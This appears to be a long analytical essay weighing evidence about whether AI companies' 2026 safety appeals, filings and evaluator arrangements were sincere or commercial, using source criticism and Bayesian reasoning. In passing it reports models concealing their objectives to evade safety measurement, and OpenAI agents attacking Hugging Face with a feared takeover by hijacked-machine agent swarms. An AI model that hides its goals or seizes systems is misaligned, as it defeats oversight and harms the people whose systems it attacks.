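The sentence about openness that OpenAI dropped in 2018 is the most revealing, because it can be compared with a private document. In January 2016 Sutskever wrote to Elon Musk, a co-founder, that it would make sense to be less open as the company got closer to building AI. He added that sharing everything was right for the time being, partly "for recruitment purposes". Musk agreed. So when OpenAI told the tax authority that it wanted to share its plans openly, this was true at the time, but it left out that two of its founders already expected the openness to be temporary and saw recruitment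 as one reason for it.

Anthropic has never been a charity, so it files no such returns. But anyone can request a copy of its certificate of incorporation from the state of Delaware, and Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety commitments, obtained several versions. Willison (2026) compared these too. In 2021 the company's stated public benefit was to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI" for humanity's cultural, social and technological improvement. Every later version up to 2024 replaced the ending with "for the long term benefit of humanity".

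The change is no evidence about Anthropic's commitment to safety, because neither version contains the word "safe" and both contain "responsibly". The certificate is a better record than a tax return in one respect, because directors and shareholders have to approve amendments. It is also somewhat easier to enforce. Under Delaware law, shareholders of a listed public benefit corporation can sue over the directors' duty to balance profit and public benefit if together they own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price, about 24,000 shares would have been enough. People harmed by the company's products cannot bring such a suit if they own no shares.

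### Anthropic's prospectus

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed an S-1, the registration statement that a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it sells shares to the public. Most of an S-1 is a prospectus, in which Anthropic had to describe itself to investors. The cover lists lawyers from two outside firms as well as four people at Anthropic, so a sentence in the filing isn't necessarily an executive's own thought.

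The founders signed a letter in the prospectus describing Anthropic as "a deeply values-driven organization". They also had a financial stake in how readers received it. According to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), the seven founders sold more than 23 million shares in the offering, worth about $1.9 billion at the offer price.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company must "balance the pecuniary interests of our stockholders" with the interests of people materially affected by its conduct and with its public benefit. This warns investors that the company may put other interests ahead of their returns, but doesn't commit it to do so. The decision not to build image and video generators is a more concrete example of forgoing profit. By Mills's reasoning, it carries some weight as evidence, since investors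 would rather hear about revenue gained. But Anthropic cited its research as well as its safety priorities, and investors also like a company that concentrates on its best product.

Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thinks that Anthropic played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety and tried to sound as much like a normal company as possible. He also notes Anthropic's claim that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Yet Anthropic lists the same process as a danger, and CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports a warning that new models could arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them. The filing is therefore fairly good evidence that Anthropic does not intend to give up this work unilaterally, whatever it thinks of the dangers.

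Anthropic describes safety as both an asset and a liability. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, an Associated Press story, quotes its belief that AI companies must invest in safety "to help ensure the responsible diffusion of this technology". Diffusion means that more people use the product, so this reason is both commercial and public-spirited. According to the same story, the company courts business customers by stressing its caution. But Anthropic also warned that its dispute with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" however the court cases ended, and could lead customers to delay purchases, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. These statements don't show whether the company would spend money on safety if doing so didn't help it commercially.

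A filing may add little to what a company has already announced, as Anthropic's account of Claude Mythos Preview shows. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it had restricted access because of the model's capabilities (summarised in Financial Express, *From AI safety startup to Wall Street*). The leaked draft from March had also mentioned the cost of running the model. A lawyer checking the prospectus would ask whether the capabilities were a real reason, which they evidently were, but not whether they were the only one.

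### Why prospectuses warn so much

In the most quoted passage of its filing, Anthropic said advanced AI might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misused it or allowed it a high degree of autonomy. Nolan notes an acknowledgment that people within Anthropic share this concern. The Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) quotes another version, in which AI poses a risk to "society" if developers don't build and deploy it responsibly. It also counts 42 uses of the capitalised phrase "Company Purpose" and notes a statement that the company can't assure anyone it will achieve that purpose.

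Before Anthropic's filing, several writers expected it to test the company's sincerity. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how the lawyers would handle existential risk. The State of AI, a trade site, argued that Anthropic had risked unusually little by talking about existential risk, and would now have to put its beliefs in a document that officers and directors sign.

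The argument is partly right about the incentives. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares can sue if a registration statement contained a material falsehood or omitted a material fact that it needed to include. The company is liable even for an innocent mistake. Its directors, the officers who signed and the underwriting banks can escape liability only by showing that they took reasonable care. Since 1995 the law has protected companies' forecasts if they come with proper warnings, but Congress excluded initial public offerings. Even in those offerings, courts tend to be lenient towards a company that warned of the specific problem that later occurred.

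So leaving out a danger can be extremely expensive, while mentioning one does little harm because investors expect a long list. The SEC considers excessive lists a problem and requires a short summary when the risk section exceeds 15 pages. Anthropic's risk section took up 93 of 335 pages, or 28%, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX, which went public in June. Jay Ritter, a scholar of public offerings, told CBS News that sprawling risk sections are common.

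Anthropic would have included the existential warning even if its executives privately thought the danger was fanciful. Its chief executive had put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, and employees had made similar statements in public. If a disaster followed, a shareholder's lawyer would start by quoting those statements, so any competent law firm would have insisted on the warning. Its inclusion is therefore almost no evidence that the executives believed it, though its absence would have been remarkable.

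The phrasing is slightly more informative. In September Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", put the odds at more than 10% within a decade and said that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. In the passages that reporters quoted from the prospectus, the danger instead depends on misuse, excessive autonomy or a lack of care. Mowshowitz complains that existential risk comes up only briefly and in the passive voice. The difference fits Mills well, since Hubinger was answering a colleague who had resigned in protest and the lawyers were addressing potential investors. The two versions don't contradict each other, and the difference doesn't show which one the executives would endorse in private.

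Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing discusses harms only as possible costs to Anthropic. It does not mention, for example, the loss of skill among workers who rely on AI. This is a reasonable complaint about public disclosure, and Chakravorti proposes a second document about risks to everyone else. But the filing's focus on investors is weak evidence of Anthropic's motives, because SEC rules require the risk section to describe what makes the investment risky. Even a company with entirely good motives would describe a pandemic there as a threat to its share price.

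Investors also have little recourse against a company that misstates its reasons for doing something. In *Virginia Bankshares v. Sandberg* (1991), the Supreme Court accepted that directors can misstate their reasons for recommending a merger, but held that shareholders could not win on that basis alone. The directors' statement also had to be misleading about the merger itself. By the same logic, an investor could sue Anthropic for claiming to have a safeguard that didn't exist, but would struggle to sue over a real one that the company had installed for publicity.

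The most trustworthy parts of the prospectus are specific, checkable and unwelcome to investors. Anthropic disclosed that its five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue. It also wrote that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline". This second disclosure goes beyond boilerplate and helps neither sales nor the company's reputation for controlling its models.

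Comparing successive versions of a filing may be more useful than reading any single one. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft in June, and The Tech Portal mentions an amended version of 2 November. Companies that start confidentially have to publish their earlier drafts before they begin marketing the shares, and the SEC's staff later publishes its correspondence with them. A reader could therefore check whether a sentence about safety was in the first draft or was added after a regulator asked for it.

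### Papers from Musk's suit against OpenAI

Litigation reveals documents that were not written for the public. Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, sued the company, Altman and Brockman in 2024. He claimed that they had accepted his donations for a charity and then turned it into a business for their own benefit. The trial took place in April and May 2026. Three of the documents made public in the dispute bear directly on motive.

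| Date | Document | What it bears on | How it first became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2016 | Sutskever's email to Musk about openness | Why OpenAI shared its research at first | OpenAI published it in March 2024 |
| September 2017 | Email from Brockman and Sutskever to Musk and Altman | Why each founder wanted control | Musk's lawyers attached it to a court filing in 2024 |
| Autumn 2017 | Brockman's diary | Whether he wanted a company for the money, the mission or both | The court unsealed it before the trial |

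In the September 2017 email, sent during negotiations over turning OpenAI into a company, Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that the structure he wanted could leave him with absolute control over AGI. They told Altman that his stated reasons for wanting to be chief executive kept changing, and asked, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They had worked closely with Altman for almost two years and still couldn't tell what motivated him, so outsiders with a few dozen emails are unlikely to do much better.

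Brockman's diary meets nearly every test of source criticism. He wrote it while the decision was still open and never meant to release it. In one entry he asked what would take him to a billion dollars, which shows that he had a financial motive and lends some support to Hedley's recollection of him. In another he wrote that if OpenAI professed commitment to its nonprofit form and became a company three months later, "it was a lie". This shows that he knew such a promise might mislead Musk, and that this bothered him. Neither entry establishes which consideration moved him, let alone what moved the other people whose agreement he needed.

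Each side chose its documents to suit its case. Musk's lawyers quoted the most damaging lines from the diary. OpenAI answered in January 2026 with a post called *The truth Elon left out*, which restored surrounding passages and argued that Musk had wanted a for-profit company too, with himself as majority owner and in control. The fuller passages do make Brockman look less calculating, but OpenAI also chose where they began and ended. It had already published two batches of emails on its website, choosing ones that showed Musk in a bad light.

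A less visible selection had already taken place during discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit when each party must hand over documents relevant to the claims, except for confidential exchanges with its lawyers. Musk's claims concerned donations and corporate form, so documents about why OpenAI delayed a model or wrote its Preparedness Framework were mostly irrelevant. Their scarcity among the exhibits therefore doesn't mean that safety was seldom discussed. OpenAI also didn't have to hand over the legal advice that may have shaped those decisions.

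Sworn testimony can still rest on what the witness heard from others. Before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Sutskever gave it a long memo on Altman's conduct. In a deposition in October 2025, he said that much of the material had come from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and that he had not checked some of the claims with the others involved. The threat of perjury gave him good reason to report honestly what he had believed, but what he had learned from Murati was still second-hand.

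The jury found that Musk had sued too late. The time limit for suing starts when a claimant knows, or should know, of the alleged wrong, so the jury didn't need to decide whether anyone had broken a promise or what their motives were. The verdict therefore doesn't support either side's account of why OpenAI's founders acted as they did, and it doesn't change the exhibits' value as evidence of motive.

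### The ExxonMobil comparison

Comparing many documents by a fixed method can reduce the influence of selection. The best-known example concerns the oil company ExxonMobil. In 2015 journalists reported that its scientists had understood climate change decades earlier, while the company cast doubt on it in public. ExxonMobil accused the journalists of cherry-picking, posted some of the internal documents online and invited people to read them all and make up their own minds.

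Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes, then both at Harvard, took up the invitation in *Assessing ExxonMobil's Climate Change Communications* (2017). They collected 187 documents from 1977 to 2014: 32 internal papers, 72 peer-reviewed publications, 47 other publications and 36 "advertorials", paid advertisements in the New York Times written in the style of opinion pieces. They coded each document as acknowledging that climate change is real and caused by humans, expressing doubt about it, doing both or taking no position.

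Among the ExxonMobil documents that took a position, 83% of the peer-reviewed papers and 80% of the internal documents acknowledged human-caused climate change. Only 12% of the advertorials did, and 81% expressed doubt. Supran and Oreskes concluded that the company had misled the public.

ExxonMobil called the study "inaccurate and preposterous" and called Supran and Oreskes activists. It later commissioned a critique from Kimberly Neuendorf, who had written a standard textbook on this kind of analysis. She objected mainly that Supran and Oreskes had coded the documents themselves, knowing where each came from, and had treated Exxon and Mobil as one company although the two merged only in 1999. Mobil had run most of the early advertorials, while Exxon had employed most of the scientists. In 2020 Supran and Oreskes published an addendum with many more advertisements and reported that Exxon,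 Mobil and the merged company had each misled the public.

The objection about the merger was sound, and the addendum largely answers it. The coding is a smaller concern, because a few disputed documents would not close so wide a gap. Mills gives us reason to expect advertisements and scientific papers to differ in tone and emphasis, but no reason to expect the answer to a factual question to change with the reader. The study was persuasive because it compared answers to a factual question. The percentages show a gap between what the company's scientists had concluded and what the company told the public. Inferring a motive also requires knowing who commissioned the advertisements and what those people had read.

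### What a study of AI developers would need

Some critics accuse AI developers of exaggerating the dangers of their models to impress customers and regulators, while others accuse them of hiding dangers to avoid delay. An equivalent study could test both accusations. If staff were consistently less worried in private than the company was in public, that would support the charge of exaggeration. If they were more worried, the case would look more like ExxonMobil's. Close agreement would suggest that the company was honest about the danger, though it might still have adopted a particular safeguard to make money.

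The hardest requirement to meet is a collection of internal documents that no litigant or leaker has selected to make a point. A court, a regulator or the company itself could supply every document from certain teams over a certain period. Researchers might read them on site and publish only the counts, which would protect trade secrets and details useful to attackers. Several companies would have to take part, because researchers can learn little from one developer's gap without knowing how large such gaps normally are.

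The study would also need questions precise enough for two coders to agree on the answers, such as whether a model could substantially help an amateur make a biological weapon. A separate set of codes could record the reasons people gave for each safeguard. The researchers should settle the questions and codes before reading any documents, and the coders should see the text without names or letterheads, which would meet one of Neuendorf's objections. Supran and Oreskes could use 32 internal papers spread over decades because the basic science was stable, but opinions about an AI model can change within weeks, so the researchers would have to compare private and public statements about the same model from the same month.

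The study would also have to account for people's roles. Exxon's internal papers came largely from scientists, and an AI company's safety researchers are likewise not typical of its executives. Finding that researchers were worried and the marketing department was not would show only a difference between departments. Any conclusion about motive would require the messages of the people who approved the safeguards.

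Such a study may also be getting harder. Executives have seen lawyers read Brockman's diary aloud, so they have good reason to write less down, set messages to delete automatically or copy in a lawyer. Some may start to write internal memos with a future jury in mind, and researchers would then have to read those memos as sceptically as press releases.

Researchers could start a more modest version now, using only public records. They could code what each developer tells investors, legislators, customers and outside scientists about the same danger, and check whether the account changes with the audience. This could not reveal private beliefs, but it could expose contradictions that a company should explain, such as telling legislators that a danger is remote and customers that it is urgent.

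## Weighing the evidence: the calls of 2026 to slow AI development

A contradiction between what a company tells legislators and what it tells customers would be one more clue to its motives when the existing clues already conflict. Observers need a way to combine such clues, preferably one that shows where two people who accept the same facts begin to disagree. Political scientists who study single decisions do this through process tracing, in which they write down rival explanations of a decision and test each against evidence of how the decision came about. In 2026 several AI companies called for the industry to slow down, while one of them, Anthropic, was preparing to sell shares to the public. The dispute over their motives suits this method because both sides argue from largely the same facts.

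### Four tests for a piece of evidence

In a 1997 guide to research methods, the political scientist Stephen Van Evera described four tests, which differ in how much passing strengthens an explanation and how much failing weakens it. Suppose a company delays a model, and the proposed explanation is that it feared misuse.

- Straw in the wind. The company's announcement mentions misuse. A company with this motive would probably mention it, but so might a company with another, so the explanation gains a little by passing and loses a little by failing.
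- Hoop. The executives knew about the risk of misuse before they decided. If they didn't, the explanation is almost certainly wrong. If they did, it survives, but so do its rivals.
- Smoking gun. Before the delay, the chief executive wrote to a colleague that she was ordering it because of misuse and that it made no business sense. Finding this message would nearly settle the matter. Not finding it would show little, since most executives never write anything so convenient.
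- Doubly decisive. A full and candid record of the meeting shows what each person argued and what changed the outcome. It would confirm one explanation and eliminate the others, but outsiders almost never have such a record.

These are four points on a continuous scale, and probability theory supplies the scale. A likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if one explanation is true than if its rival is. Bayes' rule then gives the effect of the evidence:

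*posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio*

If H is one explanation, R is its rival and E is the evidence, then P(H | E) / P(R | E) = P(H) / P(R) × P(E | H) / P(E | R). The prior odds, P(H) / P(R), are how many times more likely H seemed than R before the evidence, and the posterior odds, P(H | E) / P(R | E), are how many times more likely it seems afterwards. Odds of 3 to 1 for H correspond to a probability of 75% if H and R are the only possibilities.

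The table shows how the four tests look in these terms, starting from even odds. All the probabilities are invented.

| Test | Chance of the evidence if H is true | If R is true | Probability of H after finding it | After looking and not finding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 0.6 | 0.4 | 60% | 40% |
| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.5 | 66% | 9% |
| Smoking gun | 0.3 | 0.02 | 94% | 42% |
| Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.02 | 98% | 5% |

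Nobody can measure such probabilities for a decision that happened once. Tasha Fairfield and Andrew Charman, who did an analysis of this kind in 2017, cautioned that the numbers assigned to qualitative evidence are partly arbitrary. The arithmetic is still useful because, to do it, people must consider how likely the evidence would be if they were wrong.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI proposed

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1 for a share sale. Three days later it published *When AI Builds Itself*, by Marina Favaro and its co-founder Jack Clark, which warned that AI systems might soon build their own successors with little human help. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Anthropic thought the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier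 AI development". PYMNTS's *Anthropic Wants a Global AI Pause If Everyone Else Does* reports that Anthropic would slow down only if the other leading developers did too, under verifiable conditions.

In an essay published in June, Dario Amodei also called for a government agency with the power to block or withdraw a model, as The Decoder describes. He wanted qualified outsiders to test models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three.

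He went further on 12 September, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on developers to slow the rate at which they improve their models, and gave two reasons. Since roughly the summer, AI had been advancing much faster because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. And he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He proposed three steps:

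1. Each leading developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it does what it claims.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, China above all.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first. Amodei also made clear that pacing did not mean halting training.

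Sam Altman replied that he agreed, and that the subject had dominated discussions at OpenAI in recent weeks (The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). OpenAI had already paused some of its own training. Altman promised to match the commitment on evaluators, while Elon Musk expressed support in three words but offered no policy, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Altman also told Fortune that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because the state of AI safety made it "an ill-advised moment to go public".

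Anthropic went ahead with its own share sale and listed on 19 November. Eleven days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a five-part law that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Amodei wants developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next. Anthropic said it would try a 14-day version itself. It had also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, and was moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work.

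### The embedded evaluators

Of these proposals, the one for evaluators has led to the most actions that can be judged. Anthropic committed to it without waiting for anyone else, and an evaluator who sees internal systems can embarrass the company or leak its secrets. A company that wanted only to appear supervised would try to control what the evaluators published.

Reuters reported in October that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, because they worried about trade secrets. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms Anthropic announced a few days later, on 15 October. Six employees of METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They could not see customer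 data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can object to a redaction in public. Two lower tiers of access give evaluators less information, and those at the lowest tier need Anthropic's approval to publish.

A company interested only in appearances would not have freely chosen terms this good. But Anthropic may have been under pressure, since its negotiating position had just become public. Someone familiar with the talks told Reuters that the company had recently become more open, but did not say why.

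Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the arrangement can work. Amodei had compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies that banks accept those supervisors because the government requires them to, and that a better comparison is Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the fraud at Enron. He expects evaluators who work beside far better paid engineers to end up applying to join them. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, adds that sceptics see too many financial and personal ties between METR and Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, called the commitment excellent but thinks it has not fully held up in practice, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to hide.

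Karpf questions whether the evaluators will be effective, but a sincere company can also set up an ineffective check. The choice of evaluator matters more as evidence of motive. A company that feared real scrutiny would pick a friendly examiner, but one that wanted competent scrutiny might also pick METR, because few other organisations have the expertise.

METR has already published one substantial finding. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile newsletter article, reports that METR studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and concluded that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributed around 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. The finding supports the first reason Amodei gave in September, so his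 worry had a factual basis, but it doesn't show whether that worry was why he published.

### The argument from timing

The most common argument against the companies' sincerity is that Anthropic made its appeals close to its share sale, that a company worried only about safety would have had no reason to choose those dates, and that the appeals therefore served the sale. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) drew attention to the timing in June. Tech Trenches extended the pattern to the whole year and to product launches, noting for instance that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay.

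The dates are right, but the pattern is less striking than it looks because Anthropic had so many filings and releases in this period. About half of the days from June to November fall within eleven days of its draft filing, its public filing, its listing, or the release of Fable 5 in June, Opus 5.5 in September or Fable 5.2 in November. An appeal published on a random day would therefore have had about an even chance of looking suspicious. Three appeals published on random days would all have looked suspicious about one time in eight. The coincidence is therefore mildly surprising, but critics chose the eleven-day window after they had seen the dates.

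The second premise is weaker because there were also safety reasons to speak in September. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on its systems in July, METR had published its investigation in late August, and Anthropic's researchers had warned publicly in the week before the essay that AI might wipe out humanity.

It is also unclear whether the timing helped the share sale. Olson reports that markets around the world dipped on the Monday after the September essay. A Hindustan Times article describes speculation that Anthropic might have to amend its draft filing, accept a lower valuation or postpone the sale. Someone who wanted only a high price would have thought hard before calling for a slowdown in the company's main activity at that time. Investors paid $83 a share, above the planned range of $70 to $78, but nobody knows what they would have paid without the essay.

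The November essay came after Anthropic had sold its shares. Nolan reports that the price jumped about 7% when the market opened that morning. Tech Trenches concedes that index funds had to buy the stock by that day's close, so the essay may account for little of the rise. The founders still had a reason to care about the price. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) cites a Reuters estimate that their remaining stake was worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, so a 1% change would gain or lose them about $1.5 billion.

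### Publicity and frozen rankings

Critics who believe the appeals served Anthropic's business have proposed two main ways they might have done so, the first of which is publicity. Customers may conclude that a product dangerous enough to threaten humanity is also capable enough for ordinary work such as accounting. But Hornstein, in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers*, reports that the talk of slowing down unsettled some young companies that depend on these models. The warnings also create legal risk. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, said that if they came true Anthropic could face the "mother of all product-liability lawsuits".

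The other proposed benefit is protection from competition. Sacks calls the campaign regulatory capture, meaning that an industry shapes regulation for its own advantage. As Olson recounts, he and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley have pointed out several times that a slowdown arranged by the leading developers could freeze their lead in place. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Anthropic and OpenAI are ahead.
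2. If everyone slows down together, those who are ahead stay ahead.
3. Testing, audits and waiting periods cost a small company a larger share of its money than a rich one.
4. So Anthropic and OpenAI are calling for a slowdown in order to protect their position.

The first three premises are plausible. Hindustan Times judges that none of Amodei's proposals would seriously hurt Anthropic, since its models are already more than capable enough for the businesses that provide most of its income. A slowdown that also bound the makers of cheap open models might even help it. Amodei himself says one advantage of coordination is that developers would get time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". China's Global Times made a similar accusation at the national level, that the proposal was meant to preserve American dominance and hold back China (quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry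 Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*).

But a leading company would benefit from a joint slowdown whether or not that was why it wanted one, so the benefit alone doesn't show its motive. We can test the argument by looking at what Anthropic wanted when it was behind. Ojha observes in *Dario's Treebeard Problem* that Amodei was already arguing for regulation when OpenAI was clearly ahead, and kept doing so as Anthropic caught up. A company in second place has little reason to freeze the ranking, so this counts against Sacks and Gurley's argument.

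It counts for less, though, because what Amodei asks for has changed. Anthropic used to support laws that required developers to disclose information, and it began to ask for a slowdown only in 2026, once it was in the lead. Campaigners had called for a pause in 2023, when OpenAI led, and Amodei now writes that the idea "made little sense back then" because the models of the time were too weak to teach anyone much about controlling dangerous ones. His explanation is reasonable, but Sacks and Gurley could have predicted the same change of position. Anthropic's lead and its models' abilities grew together, so the change fits both accounts.

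The details of the proposals are better evidence, and they count against the theory that companies wanted a slowdown to hold back competitors. A waiting period before a new model may help build its successor falls hardest on whoever has the best model and lets others catch up, so a company that wanted to freeze the ranking would be unlikely to choose it. The draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress also fits the theory poorly, because a company hoping to burden its competitors with regulation would have asked for more. By Tech Trenches' account of a leak to Politico in October, only the Commerce Department could have asked a court to stop a model, and only if a disaster seemed close, with over $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries at stake. The bill would also have overridden some state laws.

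The leaked draft also gives critics reason to suspect that Anthropic was lobbying for a weaker law than it supported in public. In a November essay, Amodei demanded a much stronger law and wrote that states should mostly be free to go further. But within days of the leak, a company policy lead had said Anthropic would revise the draft's language on state laws. The essay came later, so Anthropic may have changed its mind.

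Sacks also argued that if the companies thought slowing down was important, they should do it themselves. That assumes any sincere company would slow down alone, but one may believe that doing so would only hand the lead to someone more careless. Slowing down alone is still some evidence of sincerity. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei's claim that a six-week delay is "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But no outsider saw the original schedule, so we have only Anthropic's word for the length of the delay.

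### Scott Alexander's three premises

Alexander tries to refute all the theories that talk of catastrophe is a corporate plot. He makes three claims: experts with no ties to the companies are just as worried, the companies' leaders were worried before they had companies, and the alleged plots would be "incredibly dumb".

For the first, he cites a survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, who had presented papers at the main AI conferences. In 2024 more than half of them put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 10% or more, and 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. He also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three scientists who shared a Turing Award for deep learning. Hinton worked at Google until 2023, so he is better described as a former insider. The third winner, Yann LeCun, runs an AI company worth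 $3 billion and says he isn't worried.

This refutes the suggestion that only someone with a product to sell could believe such things. It provides little evidence about Anthropic's motives, because academics would be just as worried if Anthropic's executives were complete cynics. Alexander also mentions people who left the companies at great expense to themselves, such as Daniel Kokotajlo, who risked $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Their sacrifices show that they were sincere, but not that their former employers were. Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic because he thought it was "gambling with our lives".

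The evidence for the second claim bears much more directly on the question. Alexander links to a 62-page record of a discussion on 27 October 2013, in which Amodei debated strategy against dangerous AI with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the subject. Amodei did not work in technology then, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed, so he was not taking part to promote either company. Together with the 2017 interview in which he worried about an arms race, this record makes it very unlikely that Amodei invented his fear to sell shares.

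The events of the autumn give the third claim some support. A company that tells the public its industry may kill everyone cannot control what the public then demands. Hindustan Times warned that the alarm could strengthen pressure to halt development or freeze data centre construction, which would hurt Anthropic badly. That risk makes an elaborate plot improbable, but not modest opportunism, such as publishing a sincere warning in a week when it would get the most attention.

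Alexander's premises therefore support a narrower conclusion than "not a corporate plot" may suggest. Amodei almost certainly believes what he says about the danger, but the premises don't show whether that belief was the decisive reason for a particular essay or commitment.

### Sincere and good for business

The investor Gavin Baker wrote that Amodei was surely sincere, but that his proposals "would be good for his business over the long-term" (quoted by Olson). Baker objected to a world in which a few people control intelligence, an objection that does not depend on their motives. As a prominent technology investor, he has an interest in the debate, but there is good support for both of his claims, that Amodei is sincere and that the proposals would benefit Amodei's business.

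Karpf also thinks Amodei is sincere, but he thinks the concern "takes a back seat" to commercial ambition. His evidence is that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale. Here again, a critic has treated weak evidence (a straw in the wind) as a test that the safety explanation had to pass (a hoop). Amodei holds that Anthropic can raise industry standards more effectively if it is the leading company, and staying in the lead takes a great deal of money, so someone with that belief would sell shares however frightened he was.

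OpenAI probably gave up nothing by postponing its share sale, so the delay is weak evidence of the sacrifice that Karpf wanted from Anthropic. Hindustan Times points out that OpenAI had already indicated it was unlikely to be ready before the following year, and calls Altman's remark a dig at his rival. Altman's explanation is also ambiguous, because a week of frightening headlines is a bad time to sell shares even for someone who doesn't fear AI.

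### Scoring the main items

The calculation compares two rival explanations of Anthropic's appeals, that safety was decisive in the sense of the but-for test and that commerce was. The table scores each item by which explanation it makes more likely. The row on OpenAI does the same for OpenAI's decision.

| Evidence | Favours | Weight | Main reason for the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's warnings since 2013 | Safety | Strong on belief, modest on these appeals | He had no AI company to promote |
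| Worry among unaffiliated experts | Neither | Almost none | They would worry whatever moved Anthropic |
| Closeness to the share sale | Commerce | Weak | The calendar was crowded, and the hacks also explain September |
| Advantage to leading developers | Commerce | Weak | A sincere leader would gain from a joint slowdown too |
| June offer to slow only if rivals did | Commerce | Very weak | It was cheap to make, but slowing alone may be futile |
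| Evaluators without an Anthropic veto | Safety | Weak to moderate | The company took a real risk, but chose its own examiners |
| Six-week delay to pretraining | Safety | Weak | Six weeks matters in a close race, but nobody outside can check it |
| OpenAI's postponed share sale | Neither | Almost none | OpenAI had not expected to be ready |

No evidence conclusively supports either explanation. Only the early warnings could be strong evidence, and the two sides disagree mainly about how strong that evidence is.

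In this example, all the starting odds and chances are invented. The odds that safety rather than commerce was decisive in 2026 start out even. The chance that Amodei would have given those early warnings is 0.9 if safety was decisive and 0.2 if commerce was, a ratio of 4.5. The chance of appeals so close to the share sale is 0.5 if safety was decisive and 0.7 if commerce was, a ratio of about 0.71. The posterior odds are therefore 1 × 4.5 × 0.71, or about 3.2 to 1, which gives a probability of about 76% that safety was decisive.

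A critic can accept every fact in that calculation but reject the ratio of 4.5. Many people who feared AI in 2013 now run or work for companies that sell it, and they often make decisions for commercial reasons. If the early warnings prove what Amodei believed but are weak evidence of why he made these appeals, the ratio might be only 1.5, which is also an invented figure. The odds then fall to about 1.07 to 1, and the probability to about 52%. The two estimates differ by 24 percentage points because the two people disagree about how well a person's old beliefs predict the motive for a new decision.

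Both versions leave out the possibility, suggested by Baker's remarks, that both motives mattered. A third explanation can cover the cases where both reasons were needed and those where either would have been enough. It predicts early warnings as well as the safety explanation does (0.9) and convenient timing as well as the commercial one does (0.7). If the three start out equally likely, the invented numbers from the first calculation give about 37% to safety, 11% to commerce and 52% to a mixture. The mixture does best because each of the simple explanations gives a lower probability to one of the two facts. This result depends on assuming beforehand that a mixture is at least as likely as the others, which seems fair for a company that openly says it wants to be both safe and successful.

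### How the arguments go wrong

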